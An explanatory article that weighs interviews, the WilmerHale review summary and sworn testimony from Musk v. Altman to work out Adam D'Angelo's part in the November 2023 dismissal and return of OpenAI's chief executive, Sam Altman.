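# How Later Accounts of the 2023 OpenAI Crisis Portray Adam D'Angelo

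## The November 2023 crisis and Adam D'Angelo's place on the board

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for a reversal, and within five days Altman had the job back. The directors who had voted to dismiss him were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever. D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, was the only one of the four to stay on the board after Altman's return.

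Several participants have since described the crisis, first in interviews and articles and later under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They often describe what "the board" did, but its four members did not all do the same things, so identifying D'Angelo's own part in their accounts takes some care.

### How four directors could dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its leaders added a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on what investors could earn, to raise money for computing and staff. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control of the companies beneath it. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when it announced Sam Altman's dismissal. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and held a minority stake in the for-profit side, but had no seat or vote on the board.

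The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that outperforms people at most tasks) benefits all humanity. Shareholders could not vote them out for damaging the business. In December 2023, Fortune reported, Toner maintained that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission".

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked for the company nor held equity in it: D'Angelo; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

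OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so removal required four votes. The three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, needed one of the three insiders, and Sutskever joined them. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, the plan would have failed if D'Angelo or any of the other three had refused.

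The board had been larger until the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd resigned earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, removing Altman would have taken five votes.

### From dismissal to return

- Friday 17 November: The four directors dismissed Altman over a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
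- Saturday 18 November: Investors pushed for Altman's reinstatement, and the press reported that the board was discussing it with him.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati meant to rehire them both and discussed this with D'Angelo. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Over the same weekend it briefly discussed a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic.
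- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team. Some 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised in public for his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return, under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

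Confino (2023) wrote the next day, in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming’*, that D'Angelo was the only previous director sure of a place and that talks about the other three were continuing.

Throughout the crisis, the board gave the public one reason for removing Altman. In its announcement of 17 November, it wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but it gave no examples. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Shear, the board's choice as chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public phrase, GeekWire reported. Later accounts are interesting largely because the board explained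 so little.

### Adam D'Angelo

D'Angelo was chief technology officer of Facebook from November 2006 to June 2008. He then founded Quora and has been its chief executive since June 2009, according to *Adam D’Angelo*, a director profile from the software company Asana. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018, three years before Toner.

Quora also runs Poe, a service where people chat with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Hertz Foundation's *Adam D'Angelo* shows that Poe is a Quora product, although Confino called it D'Angelo's own AI startup. D'Angelo's interest in Poe therefore came through Quora, which he led.

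In November 2023, commentators on social media and in the technology press speculated that Poe gave D'Angelo a competing interest, and so a commercial motive for moving against Altman. Poe already let its users build bots, and eleven days before the dismissal OpenAI had announced a way for customers to make their own versions of ChatGPT.

That remains speculation. The two products overlapped, and D'Angelo had no OpenAI equity to offset his interest in Quora. But the overlap and the suggestive date do not establish his motive, and three directors who had no part in running Poe voted the same way. On 21 November, Altman proposed D'Angelo for the new board in a text exchange with Microsoft executives, according to GeekWire. Altman was bargaining for his job at the time, so the proposal is weak evidence of trust, but it would be an odd choice if he believed that D'Angelo had dismissed him to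 protect a rival product.

D'Angelo is still a director of the nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation after a restructuring in 2025. In May 2026, GeekWire listed him among the foundation's eight board members, along with Taylor, the chair, and Altman, who rejoined in 2024. The foundation still controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to an announcement it made in 2026.

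### What participants said in public, 2023–2024

Toner was the first to speak, telling the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, about two weeks after losing her seat, that Altman's dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. She declined to go into specifics. According to Fortune's summary of her account, an OpenAI lawyer warned her during the crisis that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once.

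Toner said more in May 2024, in a podcast interview and in an article for *The Economist* written with McCauley. Neither woman was under oath, but both were first-hand witnesses to what the four directors discussed and decided. Both also had reputations to defend, since much of the technology industry had mocked the decision and they had lost their board seats because of it. They owned no part of OpenAI, so they had little financial reason to distort the story in either direction.

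Taylor and Summers published a reply in *The Economist* within days, also unsworn. They had joined the board only as the crisis ended and had seen none of the deliberations, so their account of the dismissal relied on others, mainly the law firm WilmerHale, whose review they had overseen. As directors, they were accountable for the company's decision to keep Altman. D'Angelo had served on "the prior board" they criticised and was still a director when they wrote, so he also belonged to the current board they spoke for.

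### Musk v. Altman and the sworn accounts

The sworn accounts of the crisis come from a lawsuit Musk brought over his donations to OpenAI. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in *Musk v. Altman*, also known as *Musk v. OpenAI*. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants broke it by turning a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The defendants denied the claims, arguing that Musk had attached no such conditions to his donations, had waited too long to sue, and was trying to hobble a competitor of his own AI company,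 xAI.

Musk's lawyers used the episode for two purposes, neither of which required a court to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The first was to discredit Altman as a witness by showing that his own directors had not trusted him. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," Steven Molo, one of the lawyers, told the jury. The second concerned Microsoft, which Musk accused of aiding the breach. His lawyers cited the text exchange of 21 November, in which Microsoft executives discussed candidates for OpenAI's board, as a sign of how much influence Microsoft had there without any formal role.

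Lawyers asked the former directors about Altman's honesty and Microsoft's influence. D'Angelo was not a defendant, and witnesses often mentioned him while testifying about other subjects.

The first sworn accounts were depositions, testimony that lawyers take before a trial. Before the trial, the court unsealed parts of 2025 depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, among others, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). Because only parts were released, a published answer can lack the questions around it.

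Sutskever's October 2025 deposition matters most for the portrayal of D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a long memo criticising Altman for the independent directors, voted for the dismissal, and then changed sides. No other witness saw the affair from so many positions, but he also had several interests at stake. At trial he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he stood to lose a great deal if Musk won. By then he was also running his own AI company, and he had to explain both the memo and his change of sides.

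The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and several of the same people testified again:

- Toner told the court that no single act had led to the dismissal, and spoke of "a pattern of behavior" in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live, noted that she had said some of this on the 2024 podcast. Her story had held steady for two years, which counts in its favour, but it was still one person's story.
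- Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the memo. He said that he later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.
- Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She had worked under Altman and then held his job for two days, but she was never a director and had no vote.
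- Nadella called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He dealt with the directors from outside, as the head of a company that was both OpenAI's largest backer and a defendant.

Altman and Taylor also testified, Altman as the man the board had dismissed and the principal defendant, and Taylor as chairman of the company on trial. This testimony deserves more weight than the articles of 2024 because the witnesses risked a perjury charge and faced cross-examination. Neither safeguard makes memory much more reliable, however, and the witnesses were recalling conversations at least two years old. The text messages of November 2023 avoid that problem by recording what Altman and Microsoft's executives proposed on a given evening, but they come from people outside the boardroom and do not show what the directors were thinking. D'Angelo wrote none of these accounts, including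 the many that discuss him.

The case ended without a ruling on any of this. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the case. The jury's verdict was advisory, so she could have rejected it, but according to Local News Matters she accepted it immediately. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the main one.

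The verdict form published in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations. OpenAI's victory therefore vindicates neither Altman nor the directors who dismissed him. Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. He had not yet filed, despite The Decoder's headline; Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying "I will be filing an appeal".

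## The decision to fire Altman: the former directors' account and the board's reply

D'Angelo voted to fire Altman, but the verdict left open why he and the other three directors acted. On 16 November 2023, he, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

D'Angelo's reasons are harder to establish because the fullest accounts come from Toner and McCauley, who mostly describe what "we" or "the board" thought. Those words refer to different people from one sentence to the next.

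### Toner's interview of May 2024

Toner gave her first long account of the dismissal in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an episode of The TED AI Show podcast released on 28 May 2024. She said Altman had for years made it hard for the directors to do their job by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She never named D'Angelo, but the table lists the places where she used a plural that might include him.

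| Toner's subject | Her words | Does this cover D'Angelo? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | "the board", "we learned" | Probably, as an outside director at the time |
| Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | "the board" | Probably |
| Inaccurate information about safety processes | "gave us" | Probably |
| Altman's attempt to remove Toner | "other board members", "our ability to trust him" | Possibly |
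| Attempts to improve the board's procedures | "we had been working at the board level" | Probably |
| Executives' complaints in October 2023 | "telling us", "sent us screenshots" | Probably |
| Loss of trust in Altman | "all four of us who fired him" | Yes |
| Weeks of discussion before the dismissal | "we talked it all over" | Very probably |
| The need for secrecy | "very clear to all of us" | Very probably |
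| Not wanting the company to fall apart | "us included" | Probably |
| How the crisis ended | "we eventually landed on" | Unclear |

Toner's phrase "all four of us who fired him" is the only one that definitely includes D'Angelo. She used it to say that the four had concluded they "just couldn't believe" what Altman told them. This attributes a loss of trust to D'Angelo, but the four may have reached that conclusion for different reasons, so not every incident on her list was necessarily one of his.

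Elsewhere, Toner is less precise about whom she means by "we." When she says "we" learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, she must mean some or all of the outside directors, because the board's other members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company that built it. The group changes again when she discusses the two executives who complained about Altman. Press reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever, so the directors who heard from both cannot include Sutskever.

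### The reasons, and D'Angelo's part in them

Toner's and McCauley's depositions fill in some of this. Jurors watched parts of the recordings on 6 and 7 May 2026.

The Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in other companies under OpenAI's name, is the only reason Toner gave in the interview that the testimony connects to D'Angelo personally. According to Toner's deposition, which Heath excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They first discussed whether it was fair for OpenAI to lend engineers' time to the fund's companies, and then why Altman, who sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, had not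 told them. In the interview, Toner had said only that Altman "didn't inform the board".

OpenAI says that it put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that it always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online post that checks her claims one by one, quotes this defence and leaves the charge unresolved. It allows that the directors might have expected Altman to mention the arrangement even if OpenAI is right about the money.

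Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, partly supports Toner's account of the release. Robertson and colleagues reported her testimony that she and the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. "Entire" is not literal here either, but the remark makes it more likely that D'Angelo objected. The silence was not necessarily misconduct, since OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT and no public evidence shows that the board had asked to hear about such releases beforehand. Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

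The charge about safety processes was the vaguest in the interview, and McCauley's deposition makes it more specific. She agreed that three incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman told the board that a safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by the joint safety board.
- He misreported the legal department as having told him that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, needed no such review.

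A lawyer put each of these to McCauley and she answered yes, so the wording is the lawyer's. She agreed to three more in the same way: ChatGPT, Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board, and his conduct towards Toner. Her answers show that she thought these incidents mattered to the board's decision, but not which of them influenced D'Angelo.

The dispute over Toner began in October 2023, when she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She said in the interview that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that, according to trial evidence, Altman told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to go, and that this director denied ever saying so. McCauley's deposition identifies her as that director. Sutskever is the only person named in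 the testimony as having heard this from Altman. Altman may have told D'Angelo the same thing, but neither Toner nor McCauley says so in her published testimony. Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

Toner gave most weight to the executives' complaints. In the interview she described two executives who spoke of a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse" and thought Altman could not change. On the recording she added that the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever later testified that D'Angelo, or the three independent directors together, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Murati's account differs from Toner's. In 2024 she denied through a lawyer that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. She said she had given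 feedback when directors asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it.

Toner also named D'Angelo in her deposition when describing two episodes that are not in the interview. In one, Altman suggested contributing several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all told him that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

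The other was an attempt to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that it seemed he needed to step down. The directors had already agreed that such a conflict meant close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. This didn't apply to D'Angelo, because Quora's Poe ran on other companies' models. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman argued instead that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director made communication inside the company difficult. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either never done so or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models.

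Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo, who had started to supervise them more actively. If she is right, D'Angelo had seen for himself how Altman treated oversight, but he may also have held a grudge. Her deposition, which gives her account rather than his, supports either explanation of his vote.

Neither Toner nor McCauley attributed the decision to any one of these incidents. Toner told the jury that "pattern of behavior" was "a phrase we used", according to testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), and said that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley's "buckets of concerns" were resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what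 the CEO was telling us," she said. Field and Lopatto's live coverage attributed the removal "primarily" to the Startup Fund, which would mean that D'Angelo's email started the whole affair. That account is hard to reconcile with Toner's own testimony, which is the better evidence.

Toner's remark about the phrase suggests that the directors had agreed on how to describe the problem. D'Angelo presumably knew that description, but we don't have his own words for the problem.

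### The article in *The Economist*

Two days before the podcast came out, *The Economist* published an article by Toner and McCauley (2024), *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. D'Angelo did not sign it. In the article, "we" usually means Toner and McCauley, which is clear because they give the years when each of them joined the board.

The two former directors argued mainly that government regulation was necessary. They had joined OpenAI's board "cautiously optimistic" that nonprofit control would protect its mission, but now thought that no such arrangement could reliably withstand the pressure for profit.

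In their passage on Altman, Toner and McCauley mix the board's experience with their own opinion. They wrote that his "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had limited the board's ability to uphold the mission, and that they believed this behaviour had undermined its oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". They also reported that executives had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). If executives told the board this, D'Angelo may well have heard it. The judgement that self-governance had failed is Toner and McCauley's alone, and D'Angelo was still taking part in that self-governance when they published it.

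D'Angelo's missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because a serving director could hardly have signed an article attacking his own company's governance, whatever he thought of the dismissal.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The board's reply relies on the WilmerHale review. The law firm began work in December 2023, interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. D'Angelo was still a director, but OpenAI announced at the time that the committee overseeing the review consisted of only Taylor and Summers. Leaving him off the committee was a sensible precaution, because his conduct was part of what WilmerHale was examining.

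In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the findings on the old board are mixed. WilmerHale concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, and the board's public statement of 17 November described its reasons accurately;
- the directors were not reacting to worries about safety, security, the speed of development, the company's money, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
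- the directors believed that they were easing internal management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company;
- they moved on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without letting Altman answer their concerns;
- they acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters that the review had also found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). All of this applies to D'Angelo as one of the four, but the summary doesn't distinguish his conduct from that of the others. He therefore shares the credit for good faith and the blame for haste equally with them, though they may have played larger or smaller parts.

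Toner's testimony supports the criticism of the process. She acknowledged that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, had not pulled their personnel files, and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

The phrase "did not mandate removal" probably means only that nothing Altman did obliged the board to dismiss him. The board could still choose to dismiss him, and WilmerHale said the directors were entitled to do so.

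### Taylor and Summers reply

Taylor first responded at the end of the podcast, when the host read a statement from him. In it, Taylor said he was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues", cited the WilmerHale review, and said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

On 30 May he and Summers answered at greater length in *The Economist*. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account, citing the finding that safety, finances and the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. They added that in six months of almost daily contact Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them and had treated his managers as colleagues. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they also argued that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had already been available for eight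 months. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that this reply answered a charge nobody had made, that Altman had created an immediate danger. The old board had instead said that he was not candid. Taylor and Summers quoted the review's finding about safety but left out its finding about a breakdown in trust, although they had overseen the review. Marcus also thought the point about ChatGPT's underlying model was beside the point, since a programmers' tool is different from a consumer product.

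Marcus is right about the omission, which is serious because the missing finding is the part of the review that matches Toner's account. But he goes too far in treating safety as something the board invented in its reply. Toner and McCauley had complained about "internal safety protocols", and three of the six incidents in McCauley's deposition concern safety reviews. The two positions are consistent if the directors were worried that Altman misinformed them about safety checks, whether or not any product was dangerous. However, a reader of the reply would not learn that this was their complaint.

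The praise for Altman's openness covers the six months after his return, when he had good reason to be careful with his new directors. It is weak evidence about the years before his firing, which were the subject of the dispute.

OpenAI has not published the full WilmerHale report. Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared it with employees, the press or the public. Heath, in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*, had already called the summary "frustratingly light on details". At trial Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said that in her view the public had not heard what really happened. In OpenAI's defence, companies seldom publish internal investigations, and the old board had been just as sparing with its own explanation. The findings may still be right, but without the full report nobody outside can check them or see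 whether WilmerHale distinguished D'Angelo's reasons from his colleagues'.

McCauley also testified that she had worried whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. As best she could recall, D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor as a candidate in the months before the crisis, and Taylor had volunteered that he had known Altman for a very long time.

### Did D'Angelo still agree with Toner in 2024?

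It is tempting to infer that he did. He voted with Toner, she explained the vote, and he never contradicted her.

The first step is secure, since he signed the document. It is also likely that he voted for the reason she gave. Her account fits the board's statement at the time and WilmerHale's finding about trust, and D'Angelo had questioned Altman's conduct well before the firing, in the Startup Fund and Hurd donation episodes. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* adds that none of the other three directors had disputed her account. D'Angelo's silence is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a sitting director has good reasons to keep quiet whether or not he agrees.

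The inference fails at its last step, which assumes that a view held in November 2023 was still held in May 2024. Toner was describing what the four had concluded before the dismissal, and one of them, Sutskever, changed sides within three days of it. There is also some evidence that D'Angelo had changed his position. When the review ended in March 2024, Taylor announced, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." Until that day, the board's only voting members were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. If "we" meant the board, it included D'Angelo, but it may have meant only the committee of Taylor and Summers. It more naturally means the board, because OpenAI introduced the quotation by reporting the board's full confidence in Altman and identified Taylor as the board's chair.

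Even so, D'Angelo's agreement in March that Altman should run the company does not show that he trusted Altman in November. He could have believed that the dismissal was justified but had failed, and that a second attempt would do more harm than keeping Altman.

### Did the reply speak for D'Angelo?

Readers could also infer the opposite, that D'Angelo endorsed the reply because he sat on the board that issued it. News coverage encouraged this inference. In the Reuters report *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala attributed the reply to "OpenAI's board" throughout.

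But only Taylor and Summers signed the reply, and their "we" does not fit D'Angelo. They wrote that they were "asked by the former board" to serve on the new one and that they chaired the committee that oversaw the review. D'Angelo was a member of the former board and was not on the committee. They also described their acquaintance with Altman in months, while D'Angelo had served on the board with him since 2018.

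Even if the article had been an official board statement, it would not have shown that D'Angelo agreed with it. A board can act by majority, and by May 2024 this one had seven members, including Altman, so D'Angelo could have disagreed with every line without the public knowing. The praise for Altman as "highly forthcoming" can therefore be attributed only to Taylor and Summers. The most that can be attributed to D'Angelo from that spring is the unanimous conclusion in March about who should lead OpenAI, which left open whether he had been wrong to vote to fire Altman.

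## The request for evidence: Sutskever's testimony about his memo

D'Angelo may have asked Sutskever for proof of his complaints about Altman before the vote. The evidence comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which he connected D'Angelo with the request for proof but did not say that D'Angelo was the first to complain or the first to suggest dismissal.

### The deposition and its gaps

Molo, representing Musk, and Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 until after eight in the evening. The transcript is more than 350 pages long, but the version published online has only 27 of them (128–132, 166–169, 300–312 and 349–353). In January 2026, Heath quoted an answer that is not on any of those pages.

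The gaps matter for D'Angelo because page 128 begins in the middle of Molo's questions about the memo, and anything Sutskever had already said about its origins is missing. Eddy later mentioned a conversation with Toner about Altman's management that Sutskever had "described", but that testimony is missing too.

Sutskever held shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

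### What Sutskever said about the request

On page 128 Sutskever confirmed that he had sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors. Molo then asked whether he had been careful about its contents, and Sutskever mentioned in reply that others had requested it. His account of the request changed over the next few answers.

| Molo's question | Who made the request | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
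| Was he careful about what he included? | "the independent board members" | The document |
| Which of them asked him to prepare it? | "most likely Adam D'Angelo" | The memo, in Molo's wording |
| What did D'Angelo say? | D'Angelo | Whether Sutskever had screenshots |
| What had caused D'Angelo to ask? | "either Adam or the three of them together" | "supporting screenshots" |

Sutskever did not remember when D'Angelo had asked him, or the exact words D'Angelo had used. He gave the version about screenshots only after Molo pressed him for his "best recollection".

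Sutskever ended up unsure whether D'Angelo had asked for the evidence alone or together with Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo was asking in either case, which makes his involvement fairly likely, but this rests only on Sutskever's uncertain memory of a conversation nearly two years earlier.

Sutskever also described a smaller request as his testimony went on. Asking a colleague whether he has screenshots is much less than commissioning a 52-page case against the chief executive, so Sutskever may have produced far more than D'Angelo had in mind. The word "supporting" implies that there were already claims to support. Sutskever confirmed this on pages 129 and 130, where he said that he had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman before he sent the memo, and that they had expressed concern.

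Sutskever had some reason to stress the request, because answering his colleagues' questions made him look better than compiling a secret file unprompted would have. But he was open about wanting Altman gone, which he probably would not have volunteered if he were trying to shift responsibility to D'Angelo.

Coverage of the trial left out most of this detail. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Sutskever had written the document "at the request of OpenAI's board". That can't be literally right, since he was hiding it from Altman and Brockman, who were both on the board. Fortune described a memo to the board but didn't mention the request. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* says he assisted in drafting a memo, although in the deposition he spoke of it as his own work. Sutskever was on the witness stand for only about an hour, so Calcalist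 may have been repeating a shorter answer he gave there. Either way, its account of the request leaves out D'Angelo. But saying that D'Angelo commissioned the memo would also go beyond what Sutskever said under oath.

### What the request says about D'Angelo

D'Angelo may have wanted screenshots because he doubted the complaints about Altman, or because he already believed them and wanted evidence to support them. Sutskever's testimony is consistent with either explanation. By then D'Angelo had his own reasons to be suspicious of Altman, including the Startup Fund and the attempt to remove him from the board, so he was probably not neutral. Still, he (or the three directors together) wanted more than Sutskever's word, which is to their credit.

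The screenshots influenced the directors. In the deposition Heath excerpted, a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman had misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo, and she answered that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Her "we" presumably includes D'Angelo, since he was one of the memo's three recipients.

### The memo

Sutskever's main charge, on the memo's first page, was that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. The following sections gave examples. One section covered the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Another, on "pitting people against each other", listed disputes involving Murati, Brockman, Sutskever himself, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI and gone on to lead Anthropic. A third alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman feedback.

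Nearly all the evidence also came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from her, and he repeatedly named her as his source when Eddy took him through the document. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction of the affair, Zvi adds that many of the screenshots were from her account on Slack, the workplace messaging service.

Some of the memo's evidence was weaker than a screenshot. The memo included an allegation about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He also admitted that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said he had since learned "the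 critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he denied that any new facts had changed his view.

This limits what D'Angelo could have learned by asking for proof. Screenshots are better evidence than recollections because they preserve what people wrote at the time. But Murati had chosen which ones to pass on, and D'Angelo had probably heard her complaints directly as well, so the memo did not independently confirm her account.

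Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". He said he had probably shown the final version to Murati before sending it, and to nobody else at OpenAI. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board.

Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, describe roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, but the memo about Altman was 52 pages. They may have counted the second memo as well, which could explain the difference.

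Farrow and Marantz name Toner and McCauley as directors for whom the memos confirmed existing concerns. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), summarising the profile, refers more loosely to "some OpenAI board members" who saw the documents as proof. Neither describes how D'Angelo reacted to the evidence, which he had probably requested. His vote suggests that it did not dissuade him, but he could have been persuaded before he read it.

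The directors also had trouble using the memo in public. According to Zvi's account of the *Journal*'s reporting, they were counting on Murati's support and felt they could not disclose how much of their information came from her. If so, D'Angelo's request produced evidence that the board could act on but not easily share, which would help explain why it gave no examples when it announced the dismissal.

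### Who raised the concerns first

Robertson reported from the trial that, according to Toner's testimony, the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. This is consistent with Sutskever's account that the independent directors, and most likely D'Angelo, asked him for material, if that request came after he approached Toner.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, supplies some of the missing dates. In a passage quoted by lennxa, in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, Hagey writes that Sutskever emailed Toner in late September 2023 to ask for a call. This was unusual, because they rarely spoke outside board meetings. On the phone he hesitated and then told her, "You should talk to Mira more." Over the next few weeks, he and Murati spoke to each of the independent directors. Combining this with the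 testimony gives a likely sequence:

1. In late September, Sutskever approached Toner and pointed her towards Murati.
2. He and Murati then talked to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.
3. After some of these discussions, D'Angelo asked Sutskever for screenshots, either alone or with the other two.
4. Sutskever put together the memo, largely from Murati's material, and sent it to all three.
5. The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November.

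Sutskever is the only source for the order of the third step, and nobody has given it a date. The rest has better support. Eddy's question about the conversation with Toner shows that Sutskever had described one himself, and he didn't correct her when she said it concerned Altman's "management problems".

Hagey also reports that the independent directors were in touch daily, which was how they discovered what she calls a "particularly egregious lie" by Altman. This regular contact may help explain why Sutskever couldn't say whether one director or three had asked him for evidence. D'Angelo could have asked on behalf of all three.

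Not all of the directors' doubts came from Sutskever. D'Angelo had asked about the Startup Fund without prompting from Sutskever, so Toner's "starting point" is best understood as the start of the discussions that led to the dismissal.

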